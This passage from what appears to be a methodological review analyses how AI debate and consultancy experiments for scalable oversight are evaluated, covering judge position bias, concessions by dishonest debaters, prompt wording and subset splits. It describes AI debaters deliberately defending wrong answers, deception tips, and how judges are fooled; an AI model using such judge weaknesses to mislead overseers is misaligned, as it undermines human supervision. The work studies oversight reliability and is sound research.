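A test based on ranks is even more restrictive. There are 56 ways to pick three datasets out of eight. If the three with a hidden text had the three largest advantages for debate, the two-sided p-value would be 2/56, or 0.036, and no other result could give a lower one. As for a change of sign, debate would win on all three hidden-text datasets one time in eight even if it had no true advantage on such tasks. The image tasks can't support a claim about images at all, because one dataset gives no information about how much such datasets vary. (Debate and direct answering didn't differ significantly there, with p = 0.11.)

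The datasets within each group differ, so the effect of debate could easily vary a lot between them. QuALITY questions can't be answered reliably without the story, while BoolQ asks about facts from Wikipedia that a judge model may be able to answer without the source text. Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong, all on tasks without a hidden text. On a synthetic logic task, the judge's reasoning errors explained 11 of 12 failures. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, half of the failures involved ambiguous questions. There is no obvious reason why debate should have the same effect on these two tasks.

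GPQA, a graduate-level science dataset, may provide the best evidence about hidden text because it appears both with and without an expert's explanation. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the hidden text from that of the dataset. But with 128 questions in each version and the same discordance rate, the margin of error on the interaction would be about ±12 points, and the result would apply only to GPQA.

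### Judges with mainstream and sceptical beliefs

Rahman and colleagues did test their interaction. They screened 650 people and selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judge rated claims from a set of 121 as true or false, then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant and answered again. The AIs could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask questions.

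| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% (232 sessions) | 63.4% → 56.0% (227 sessions) | +15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% (216 sessions) | 59.3% → 64.3% (221 sessions) | +4.7 |

Their model accounts for repeated judgments by the same person and for experience with language models. The estimated odds ratio for a correct answer with debate is 1.55 times as large for mainstream judges as for sceptical ones, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.74 and p = 0.13. A rough calculation from the table gives a similar result, with an interaction of about 10.5 points, a standard error of 6.3 and a p-value of about 0.10. The data suggest, but do not establish, that debate has a bigger advantage among mainstream judges.

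Debate led in both groups, so the results provide no evidence of a reversal. The change-of-sign test compares positive differences with negative ones, and all the differences here are positive.

Rahman and colleagues also say that debate equalizes performance across belief groups while consultancy favors sceptics. Accuracy after debate was nearly the same in both groups, while after consultancy it was 8 points lower among mainstream judges than among sceptics. But the consultancy gap wasn't significant either (p = 0.11), so it's unclear whether there was a real difference between the groups for debate to reduce.

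One comparison suggests a real difference between the groups. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept the right answer in 39.5% of 76 sessions and sceptics in 60.9% of 64. That gap has a p-value of about 0.01 if the sessions are independent, though it is the largest of four such gaps. Perhaps mainstream judges more readily trusted a confident AI that cited scientific sources.

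The model accounts for variation between judges but not between claims, and each claim came up about seven times. The average workloads imply that only about 51 of the 68 judges took part in debates. If the others differed in ability, their absence from the debates could have affected the overall comparison between debate and consultancy.

### Interactions in newer experiments

Carro and colleagues planned their human experiment to detect an interaction between protocol and prior belief, but they report no result for it in their main text. They test several other interactions and leave the full results to an appendix.

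The clearest reversal so far comes from their AI experiments, in which Claude Sonnet 4 judged specific claims after being prompted with a true or a false general belief:

| Prompted belief | After debate | After consultancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 93% | 75% | +18 |
| False | 8% | 21% | −13 |

The percentages are consistent with 198 debates and 100 consultancies for each belief. If these are treated as independent, the differences are 3.9 and −2.9 standard errors from zero, and the change-of-sign test gives p of about 0.002. The true standard errors are larger because the claims come from only ten topics. The reversal would lose statistical significance if they were about 1.7 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2 between judgments on the same topic. The reversal therefore looks reliable for this judge unless the correlation is at least that high.

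The reversal also has a simple explanation. A judge that ignores the arguments and follows its own belief will almost always be right when the belief is true and almost never when it is false. A judge that follows the consultant will be right half of the time in both cases. Debate left Claude Sonnet 4 close to its starting belief, while a single consultant often changed its answer. The protocols averaged 51% and 48% across the two cases, so the reversal doesn't show in the overall result.

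Prompting a model to hold a false belief is an imperfect substitute for a judge who really holds one. The prompt told the judge to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise it if given strong reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory.

The same paper shows how the evidence for an interaction can be much stronger than the evidence for a change of sign. After a debate, panels of seven AI judges discussed the answer. Discussion raised accuracy by 6.0 points in panels that mixed different models and personas (p = 0.006) and lowered it by 2.9 points in panels made up of one model (p = 0.13). The difference between those changes was significant (p < 0.001). The p-value for a change of sign depends on the weaker of the two results, so it is about 0.065, half the published 0.13, or less if the 0.13 already includes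 a correction. Mixed panels clearly gained more from discussion than single-model panels did, but it is less certain that discussion harmed the single-model panels.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports that its method, in which two AIs try to settle their disagreement, lost to debate in 2 of 12 conditions, by 3.6 and 6.8 points. The intervals for both losses include zero, so each loss is at most 1.96 standard errors from zero. The squares of those two distances add up to at most 7.7, below the threshold of about 12.6 for twelve conditions. Whatever the discordance rate was, these two losses don't show that the ranking changes.

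The paper also claims that the method helps weak judges and that debate is better for stronger ones. The method's average advantage over debate was +6.3 points for the weakest judges and −3.7 and −2.8 points for the two stronger groups, but the main text gives no interaction test. If we use a discordance rate of 0.30 and treat the three groups as independent, the change-of-sign test gives p of about 0.13. The advantage probably shrinks as judges get stronger, but it is unclear whether it becomes negative. The pattern also comes from only one of the study's two pairs of AIs.

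Elasky and colleagues' results show the opposite, a convincing interaction without a reversal. On the same programming problems, debate's advantage over consultancy was 14.0 points for one pairing of debater and judge (p < 0.001) and 1.4 points for another (p = 0.23). Those p-values imply standard errors of at most 4.3 and about 1.2 points. The two advantages therefore differ by at least 2.8 standard errors, which gives a p-value below 0.005. After a Bonferroni correction for all ten possible pairwise comparisons, the p-value is still just under 0.05.

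The team attributes the difference to the critic. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic and judge were about equally good at spotting wrong solutions, and judges checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken. This finding is more useful than a list of winners because a developer could measure both properties before choosing a protocol. But the rule comes from five pairings, and the team found it after seeing which ones benefited, so they present it as a hypothesis.

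## Answer order and prompt wording

Experimenters choose which answer the judge sees first and how to word everyone's instructions, and either choice can favor one protocol over another. The tests so far don't account for any resulting bias, because they treat measured accuracy as a noisy but unbiased estimate of true accuracy. Asking more questions doesn't reduce this bias.

### Three ways to order the answers

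Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 60% when it comes second. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders is 75%.

Experimenters can put the correct answer first on every question, toss a coin to set the order for each question, or have the judge answer each question in both orders and average the results. The table shows what each design would measure. For the design with both orders, it assumes that the judge gets 60% of the questions right in both orders, 30% only when the correct answer comes first, and 10% in neither order.

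| Design | Questions | Judgments | Expected accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer always first | 128 | 128 | 90% | 2.7 points |
| Random order | 128 | 128 | 75% | 3.8 points |
| Both orders | 128 | 256 | 75% | 3.0 points |
| Random order | 256 | 256 | 75% | 2.7 points |

The fixed order gives a precise but biased estimate. Its 95% interval would run from about 85% to 95%, far from the true average of 75%. The other designs are unbiased and differ only in precision. Judging each question in both orders gives a more precise estimate than judging it in one, but for the same number of judgments, using a new question each time is slightly more precise.

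Researchers still make the mistake of using a fixed answer order. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) built a benchmark to test whether AI judges give the same verdict when an instruction is reworded. They had to withdraw an earlier version, partly because it put the correct answer first in every two-way comparison, so a judge that always answered "A" would have looked perfect.

### How a fixed order can reverse a ranking

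If every protocol had the same position bias, a fixed order would raise all the accuracies equally and leave the ranking alone. The trouble starts when the bias differs between protocols. Let *b* be half the gap between a judge's accuracy with the correct answer first and with it second, so *b* is 15 points for the judge above. With the correct answer always first, the expected difference between debate and direct answering is

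*δ* + *b*(debate) − *b*(direct answering).

In an invented example with two judges, one prefers the first answer, the other prefers the second, and both biases are stronger in debate.

| Judge | Protocol | Correct first | Correct second | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers first | Debate | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Prefers first | Direct answering | 82% | 76% | 79% |
| Prefers second | Debate | 68% | 82% | 75% |
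| Prefers second | Direct answering | 78% | 80% | 79% |

Debate is truly 4 points worse for both judges, but if the correct answer always came first, it would look 8 points better for one judge and 10 points worse for the other. With enough questions, both differences would be statistically significant, and the change-of-sign test would indicate a reversal that doesn't exist.

Real judges can be even more biased than this. Carro and colleagues generated each debate once and then swapped the two sides' arguments, so judges saw every debate in both orders. Among the judges were three small open models, which the team had prompted with a true general belief about the topic:

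| Judge | Before the debate | After, correct side first | After, correct side second | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% | 62% |

If Carro and colleagues had always put the correct side first, debate would have appeared to raise all three judges' accuracy, by 5 to 18 points. Averaged over both orders, debate lowered their accuracy by 7 to 15 points. This assumes that accuracy before the debate doesn't depend on the order. The choice of order therefore determines whether debate ranks above or below a judge's own first answer, and its effect is far larger than the sampling error in an experiment of this size.

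### Why two studies gave different advice

Khan and colleagues found that AI judges often changed their verdict when the same arguments appeared with positions A and B swapped. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the most biased under every protocol. GPT-4-Turbo was about as biased as the human judges, except that the humans were more biased when they had no transcript.

When swapping the answers changed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict, its average confidence was lower, but in 25% of these cases it was over 98% confident both times. (The paper's wording is "25% of the total cases", which most likely refers to the changed verdicts.) A developer therefore can't find the order-dependent verdicts just by looking for low confidence. The team had expected confidence near 50% for these verdicts, since they should be the close calls.

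Khan and colleagues advise judging every transcript in both orders, and they did this for their own results with AI judges. They wrote the debaters' prompts without referring to positions or names, so that the same transcript would make sense in either order.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether judging with both answer orders is worth the extra runs. They found no significant change in mean accuracy from using both orders instead of one, and only a small reduction in variance. Judges often had a position bias, which was stronger in debate than in the other protocols. They concluded that randomizing the order is enough.

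A footnote in the same paper explains most of the disagreement. Kenton and colleagues learned through private communication that Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first when they used a single order. Adding the second order therefore removes a bias from Khan and colleagues' design. Kenton and colleagues randomized the order in their single-order design, so adding the second order could only reduce noise.

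The null result on mean accuracy was almost guaranteed. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 50% with either a random order or both orders, so the comparison can't show whether judges are biased. Kenton and colleagues measured bias separately by looking at which position the judges chose. The small reduction in variance is also unsurprising. For a judge that is right 78% of the time in one order and 72% in the other, judging both orders would shrink the standard error on 128 questions only from 3.8 to about 3.7 percentage points.

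The studies also differed in how much computation the second order required. Khan and colleagues reused the transcript. Each of the six turns in one of their debates was the best of 16 candidate arguments, so a debate took at least 96 arguments to produce, and judging it a second time took almost no computation by comparison. Kenton and colleagues generated a new debate for the second order, which doubled the computation, so they could have asked a new question for the same amount.

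Each piece of advice therefore suits the study it came from. Random order is fine when questions are plentiful, but judging each transcript in both orders is better when questions are scarce or debates are expensive. Judging in both orders also shows which verdicts depend on the order. For the judge in the first table, verdicts that stay the same when the order is swapped are right 86% of the time, compared with 75% overall. With either design, researchers should use the same order for every protocol on a given question, so that an unlucky draw affects all the protocols alike.

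### Position bias in current judges

The judges in those two studies are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models in the spring of 2026. They measured how far the share of verdicts for the first answer was from 50%, which for a two-way choice is the size of *b* in the formula above. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have compared, the difference was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. For GPT-5.4, this means a gap of about 17 points between the two orders. Norman and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the bias may differ in normal use.

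More capable judges tend to be less biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) also found that using stronger judges reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. But capability is a poor predictor of how biased a particular model will be. The bias was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 points for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Repeating the test with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal the bias either. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when the same question was repeated in the same order, but it was the most biased of the 21 models.

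The direction of the bias can also change from one experiment to the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions (p = 0.024). When *BayesJudge* (2026) used the same model to compare summaries, it chose the same position in both orders in 300 cases, and in 273 of them that was the second position. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in 794 of 795 such cases, although its bias in Norman and colleagues' test was only 4.1 points. Order strongly affected Qwen2.5-7B in Carro and colleagues' debates, but it affected Qwen2.5-7B less than GPT-4o when Rahman and colleagues used both to judge debates about COVID-19 and climate claims. Researchers therefore have to measure a model's position bias with their own task and protocol, because they can't correct for it using a published figure.

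A judge can also be sensitive to order without preferring either position. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had AI judges decide legal disputes after reading arguments from two AI advocates, and then reversed the order of the parties. Eight of the judge models significantly preferred one position. GPT-5.1 showed no significant preference, choosing the first party 50.9% of the time, but reversing the order still changed 17.2% of its decisions. Some of those changes may be random, because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt.

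The share of changed verdicts also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues report a median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 13% to 38%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench. If the answer order is fixed, these differences could produce false reversals between tasks as well as between judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found higher rates for small models on its own questions, from 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76% for Llama 3 8B.

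There is less evidence about people. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first could have been easier. Randomly assigning two stories to each order would put the two easiest together one time in three, so we can't tell from these data whether speaking first helped.

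### Concessions

The wording of the debaters' and consultants' prompts can affect the ranking too. Developers train most models to be honest, so a model that has to defend a wrong answer sometimes admits that the other answer is correct, which Khan and colleagues call a concession. Concessions make the judge's task trivial and are much more common when the model is defending the wrong answer, so they raise measured accuracy.

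After Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of their consultant prompt, consultants conceded on an extra 3% of all questions. If only dishonest consultants concede, this can raise consultancy's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, because dishonest consultants account for half of the average. That is small compared with the 22-point gap between debate (76%) and consultancy (54%) for their AI judges, but it would matter for a gap of 2 or 3 points.

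Concessions can have a larger effect when they are more common on one task than another. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time after a proper debate and always right after a concession, and its accuracy with direct answering is 74%:

| Task | Wrong side concedes | Debate | Direct answering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5% | 71.5% | 74% | −2.5 |
| Mathematics | 25% | 77.5% | 74% | +3.5 |

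This reversal would persist however many questions were tested, but it would show only that the debaters are worse at arguing for wrong answers in mathematics. A developer who chose debate for mathematics because of this result would be relying on the dishonest debater to admit that its answer is wrong.

The concession rates in this example are invented, but the contrast is realistic. Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY for debate experiments partly because a long story has quotes that make a wrong answer look plausible. Their debaters often conceded on datasets such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and changing the prompts didn't fix this. Papers that compare protocols across tasks should therefore report the concession rate for each protocol and task.

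Khan and colleagues also warn against choosing prompts by judge accuracy, because a prompt that makes debaters concede more often will look like an improvement. They instead chose prompts by how often the debater won across both right and wrong answers, and they gave both sides the same prompt. When they gave the dishonest debater tips on deception, judge accuracy rose, usually because the debater admitted to defending the wrong answer.

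Prompts that worked for one model often failed for another. Khan and colleagues first developed their prompts with Claude 2, and some of the improvements disappeared with GPT-4-Turbo, so they began testing every change on both. Adding a message in which the debater confirmed its assigned answer clearly helped Claude 2.1, mostly by reducing concessions. Describing how the judge would score the debate helped Claude 2.1 slightly and GPT-4-Turbo not at all. If researchers tune their prompts on one model and then compare several, the model they tuned on has an advantage, and a difference between debaters or judges may come from the tuning.

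The judge's prompt can matter as much as the debaters'. In these debates, software marks each quote as verified if it appears in the story. With Khan and colleagues' first judge prompts, the judge believed unverified quotes as readily as verified ones. After they explained the quote system more fully and told the judge to take it into account, the judge gave unverified quotes less weight. Researchers who kept the first prompts could have concluded that AI judges can't tell real evidence from fabricated evidence.

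Kenton and colleagues adapted Khan and colleagues' prompts, which gave consultants twice the word limit of debaters, but asked both for at most 150 words per turn. Their judges therefore read about twice as much argument in a debate as in a consultancy, which may explain part of debate's lead over consultancy in that study.

### Worked examples and written reasoning

The two studies also disagree about two common ways to improve a judge. The first is few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the judge's prompt. Khan and colleagues found that a few examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in debates by about 6 points, but that GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse as they added more. Kenton and colleagues tried up to six examples and found no significant improvement overall.

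The 6-point gain is probably a little too high, because Khan and colleagues tried several different numbers of examples, and the best of several results is usually partly luck. The studies also used different judges and tasks, though, so both findings may be correct.

The second method is to have the judge write out its reasoning before it answers. Kenton and colleagues found that this either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. They suggest that a weak judge who reasons independently may ignore better reasoning from the debaters. Khan and colleagues had their judge write out its reasoning several times and took a majority vote. Three votes raised accuracy in debates by about 4 points, but Khan and colleagues don't say how much of the gain came from the reasoning rather than the voting. GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse at judging when they fine-tuned it to imitate human judges' written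 reasoning, although training it to give just the correct answer had helped.

The number of votes may seem like a neutral choice, but it can also favor one protocol. In consultancy, additional votes lowered accuracy by up to half a point. A researcher who switched from one vote to three would increase debate's lead over consultancy by 4 points or more without changing any transcript. That is about as large as debate's advantage over direct answering with GPT-3.5 as judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

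### The best of several baselines

Direct answering can also be prompted in several ways, and comparing debate with the best of them gives the baseline an advantage. Khan and colleagues did this in an early experiment on ten datasets, in which GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself and the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. For each dataset, their chart compares debate with a "single-model" result, the best of four methods: a plain question, a question with five examples, written reasoning, and a prompt that asks for a plan before the solution. Debate beat the single-model result only on TruthfulQA.

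If debate and the other four methods were equally accurate on every dataset, each would come first one time in five. Debate would beat the best of the other four on two datasets out of ten on average, and on one or none 38% of the time. Losing to the best of the four on nine datasets out of ten is therefore weak evidence that debate is worse than a typical direct-answering prompt.

The selection also inflates the baseline's lead. With 128 questions, a true accuracy of 80%, and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of any two methods, the highest-scoring of four equally good prompts will score on average about 2.6 points above its true accuracy. This alone could produce a lead of 2 or 3 points, but not 10.

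A strong baseline is useful because a developer considering debate wants to know whether it beats the best available alternative. Some prompts are better than others on some datasets; written reasoning, for example, usually helps with mathematics. The fair way to compare debate with the best alternative is to choose a direct-answering prompt on one set of questions and test it against debate on another. Debate should get the same number of attempts, so a team that tries four baseline prompts should also try four versions of debate and choose among them in the same way.

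Kenton and colleagues used one default prompt for direct answering, which avoids the selection problem but could make the baseline too weak. This is probably a minor concern, since they found that neither examples nor written reasoning helped their judges much. But the two studies' results on tasks without a hidden text aren't directly comparable. The other study compared debate with the best of four prompts, so debate would look worse there even if the judges and questions had been identical.

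### How much rewording changes a verdict

In 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how rewording an instruction affects 25 judge models. They compared pairs of instructions with the same meaning, such as judging whether a statement is "factually correct" and judging whether it is "accurate". A judge may also give different answers to the same prompt, so they measured that variation and subtracted it.

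| Task | Extra disagreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Choosing between two texts is the task most similar to judging a debate, and the effect there is fairly small. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show an effect above 2 points only for coherence and factual accuracy. A 4-point increase in changed verdicts also usually moves accuracy by less than 4 points, because some changes fix errors and others introduce them.

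Other recent results are roughly consistent with this. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B judged 299 conversations with two different prompts and gave the same verdict on 92% of them. It agreed with other judge models on 77% to 90%, so changing the judge changed more verdicts than changing the prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two equivalent prompts led to the same majority verdict on 8 of 10 questions for one judge and 7 of 10 for another. The true rate of disagreement between those prompts could be anywhere from about one in ten to one in two.

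These studies reworded only the judge's instructions. Oversight experiments also use prompts for debaters and consultants, and Khan and colleagues' experience suggests that those prompts may matter more.

### Treating prompts as a sample

Most papers report results for one set of prompts, with an interval that reflects only the choice of questions. But the claim is usually about debate in general, not debate with one particular wording. In that case the prompts are a sample too, and researchers can't estimate from one set how much results vary with wording.

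Suppose debate's true advantage varies between reasonable sets of prompts with a standard deviation of *τ*. If researchers average over *k* sets, and the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of *s*, the total standard error is about

√(*τ*² / *k* + *s*²).

With 640 questions and a discordance rate of a quarter, *s* is about 2 points. No published figure gives *τ* for debate against direct answering, so the 3 points in this table is only an illustration:

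| Sets of prompts | Questions per set | 95% margin on debate's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | ±7.0 points |
| 5 | 128 | ±4.7 points |
| 20 | 32 | ±4.1 points |

A typical paper would report an interval of ±3.9 points, which is correct only for the exact prompts used. Dividing the questions among five sets of prompts cuts the full margin by a third without extra debates or judgments. The only added work is writing the prompts, and a language model can draft most of them.

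To estimate *τ* itself, it's better to ask the same questions with every set, so that differences between the sets can't come from differences in the questions. With only five sets, though, the 95% interval for *τ* would run from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, even without noise from the questions.

Several recent papers on AI judges already analyze prompts this way. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompt styles as a sample of commonly used strategies. It estimates how much of the variation comes from the prompt, the model, and combinations of the two, and finds that the prompt's share is small. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) fits a model in which each item has one true quality, while each version of the prompt has its own strictness and sensitivity to quality. In an experiment on oversight protocols, the simplest equivalent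 is to add a prompt effect to the mixed-effects model and let debate's advantage vary by prompt.

With dozens of prompts, researchers can also test which features of the wording matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) labeled 50 judge prompts on six features, such as whether the prompt calls the judge an expert. It then shuffled the labels within each experiment to test whether any feature was associated with agreement between judges, and applied Holm's correction.

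The most useful result to report in a comparison of protocols is debate's advantage under each set of prompts, along with the average and the spread. Readers can then see whether the advantage changes sign from one set to another.

With GPT-3.5 as judge, debate's advantage over direct answering is borderline significant (p = 0.037), and variation between prompts could easily make it nonsignificant. If the advantage varied between prompts with a standard deviation of just 1 point, the p-value for a claim about debate in general would be about 0.06, and with a standard deviation of 3 points it would be about 0.25. Debate's 22-point lead over consultancy among Khan and colleagues' AI judges would still be highly significant in either case.

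## Subsets and outcome measures that change the ranking

Researchers can also change a ranking without collecting new data by counting only some of the questions or scoring the same verdicts differently. One of the five candidate reversals, Kenton and colleagues' open-role result, depends on both choices.

### Letting the AI choose its answer

In open consultancy, the consultant picks the answer it defends. Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposed this and argued that it can work even with an AI that may be scheming, as long as developers train the AI to be as convincing as possible. In open debate, one debater (the protagonist) picks an answer and the opponent defends the other one.

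Kenton and colleagues tested open debate and open consultancy without any training or new sessions. They treated Gemini Pro 1.5's direct answer to each question, which it gave with access to the text if there was one, as its choice. For open consultancy, they kept only the half of the existing consultancies in which the model had been assigned that answer. For open debate, they reused all the existing debates and labeled the side arguing for that answer as the protagonist.

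On tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both protocols, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

The reversal appears when the questions are split by whether the AI chose the correct answer. Judges did slightly better with open consultancy when the AI chose correctly, but much better with open debate when it chose incorrectly. In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

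### How few questions the split leaves

The AI chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one, and 71% of those with images. The table shows how many questions that leaves and how large each lead must be to pass the change-of-sign test, assuming the protocols disagree on 40% of the wrong choices and 20% of the right ones.

| Task type | Wrong choices | Margin on one accuracy near 50% | Lead debate needs | Right choices | Lead consultancy needs |
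|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 46 | ±14 points | 15 points | 338 | 4 points |
| No hidden text | 102 | ±10 points | 10 points | 538 | 3 points |
| Images | 37 | ±16 points | 17 points | 91 | 8 points |

Having four judges doesn't help much with the text tasks, because they all judged the same questions.

Kenton and colleagues show the accuracies for these subsets only in a chart. To illustrate with numbers that fit their description, suppose judges in open consultancy are right 90% of the time when the AI chose correctly and 10% when it didn't, and judges in open debate are right 82% and 40% of the time. Debate's 30-point lead on the wrong choices would then have a 95% interval of about 13 to 47 points on tasks with a hidden text, 19 to 41 on tasks without one, and 11 to 49 on tasks with images. A lead of that size would be distinguishable from zero in all three task types, but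 a 10-point lead would be doubtful in all of them.

Debate's advantage on the AI's mistakes is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The evidence for the other half of the reversal may be weaker, because "slightly better" could mean 2 or 3 points, which wouldn't pass a significance test even with 338 questions.

### Why the AI's mistakes are unusual questions

The questions a strong model gets wrong aren't a random sample. Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, with ordinary consultancy, in which it is assigned the wrong answer once for every question. Judges did worse against consultants that had chosen the wrong answer than against those assigned it. Kenton and colleagues hypothesize that the questions the AI gets wrong are harder than average. The AI may also argue better for a wrong answer that it would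 have chosen itself.

Mistakes in the answer key are also concentrated in this subset. If 2% of the 640 marked answers without a hidden text were wrong, and the AI disagreed with the key on all of them, they would account for 13 of the AI's 102 "wrong choices". A judge who sensibly believed the AI on those 13 would be counted as fooled, which inflates debate's lead.

Faulty answer keys can also hurt debate. Elasky and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, in which the judge's false positive rate was 90% in debate and 30% when it saw only the solution. They traced this to ambiguous specifications and faulty tests. When they later reviewed the benchmark, an automated check found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks.

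The split creates another artifact when Gemini Pro 1.5 is also the judge. On tasks without a hidden text, the split sorts questions by whether the model's direct answers were right, so direct answering necessarily scores 0% on the questions it got wrong and 100% on those it got right. Any procedure that changes some of its answers will seem to help on the first group and hurt on the second.

Catching many of the AI's mistakes also isn't enough to recommend a protocol. A judge who tossed a coin would catch half of them, which is more than judges catch under either protocol in the illustration.

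### The break-even error rate

Overall accuracy is an average over the two groups, weighted by how often the AI errs. Let *g* be consultancy's lead when the AI chooses correctly, and *h* debate's lead when it chooses wrongly. If the AI is wrong on a share *e* of questions, the protocols tie when (1 − *e*)*g* = *eh*, which gives

*e* = *g* / (*g* + *h*).

With the illustrative leads of 8 and 30 points, the break-even error rate is 8/38, or 21%. The table applies those same leads to the three error rates in the experiment:

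| AI's error rate | Open consultancy | Open debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 80.4% | 77.0% | −3.4 |
| 16% | 77.2% | 75.3% | −1.9 |
| 29% | 66.8% | 69.8% | +3.0 |

The overall ranking reverses even though neither protocol gets better or worse at handling a right or wrong choice. The error rate depends on the model's strength and on which dataset the experimenters choose. For example, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* deliberately uses reasoning tasks that frontier models sometimes answer incorrectly.

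The break-even rate is imprecise. With 46 wrong choices, the interval for *h* runs from 13 to 47 points, so even if *g* were known exactly, the break-even rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 38%.

It also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Elasky and colleagues point out that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. If accepting a wrong answer is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, the break-even rate falls from 21% to 8%, and debate is the better choice at all three error rates in the table.

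### The same split with newer models

Elasky and colleagues' proposers also chose their own answers, and the published error rates can be split the same way. The intervals here are calculated with the two protocols treated as independent samples.

| Debater and judge | Wrong solutions | Caught after consultancy | Caught after debate | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 51% | 78% | +27 (8 to 46) |
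| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 47 | 30% | 53% | +23 (4 to 43) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 258 | 39% | 67% | +28 (19 to 36) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 318 | 58% | 58% | 0 (−8 to 8) |

In the fifth pairing, debate caught a share of wrong solutions about 5 points lower than consultancy did, but the comparison is rough because the consultancies covered a larger set of problems than the debates.

Three of the five pairings support the claim that debate helps judges catch an AI's mistakes. In the four pairings above, judges accepted correct solutions as often after debate as after consultancy, or up to 3 points more often. Those results therefore show no trade-off and have no break-even rate.

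This is probably because the critic in this experiment could agree with the proposer, and did for 95% to 99% of the correct solutions in those four pairings. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the opponent had to attack correct answers too. The disadvantage of open debate may therefore come from forcing one debater to disagree.

### Accuracy and macro-F1

Elasky and colleagues avoided plain accuracy because a judge can score well on it by always giving the same verdict. About 74% of the solutions in the Qwen3.5-122B pairing were right, so a judge that accepted everything would have about 74% accuracy. Its macro-F1 would be only 42%, because its F1 on the wrong solutions would be zero.

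The choice of measure changes the size of the reported benefit and can change its sign. For that pairing, debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points over consultancy, but accuracy by only 7.4. The share of all problems on which the judge accepted a wrong solution fell by 7.3 points, the same improvement that the table above reports as 28 points. For the Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B pairing, debate is 1.2 points ahead on accuracy but 0.2 behind on macro-F1. Both differences are small enough to be noise, and the two scores cover slightly different sets of problems.

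### Performance gap recovered

Another common measure expresses a protocol's gain as a share of the gain that expert knowledge would give:

performance gap recovered = (protocol − unaided) / (expert − unaided).

"Unaided" is the judge's accuracy when it answers directly, and "expert" might be its accuracy when it can read the hidden text. Researchers also use the measure to study weak-to-strong generalization, where a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. EleutherAI's *weak to strong* describes that setup as a simulation of people giving imperfect training data to a superhuman model.

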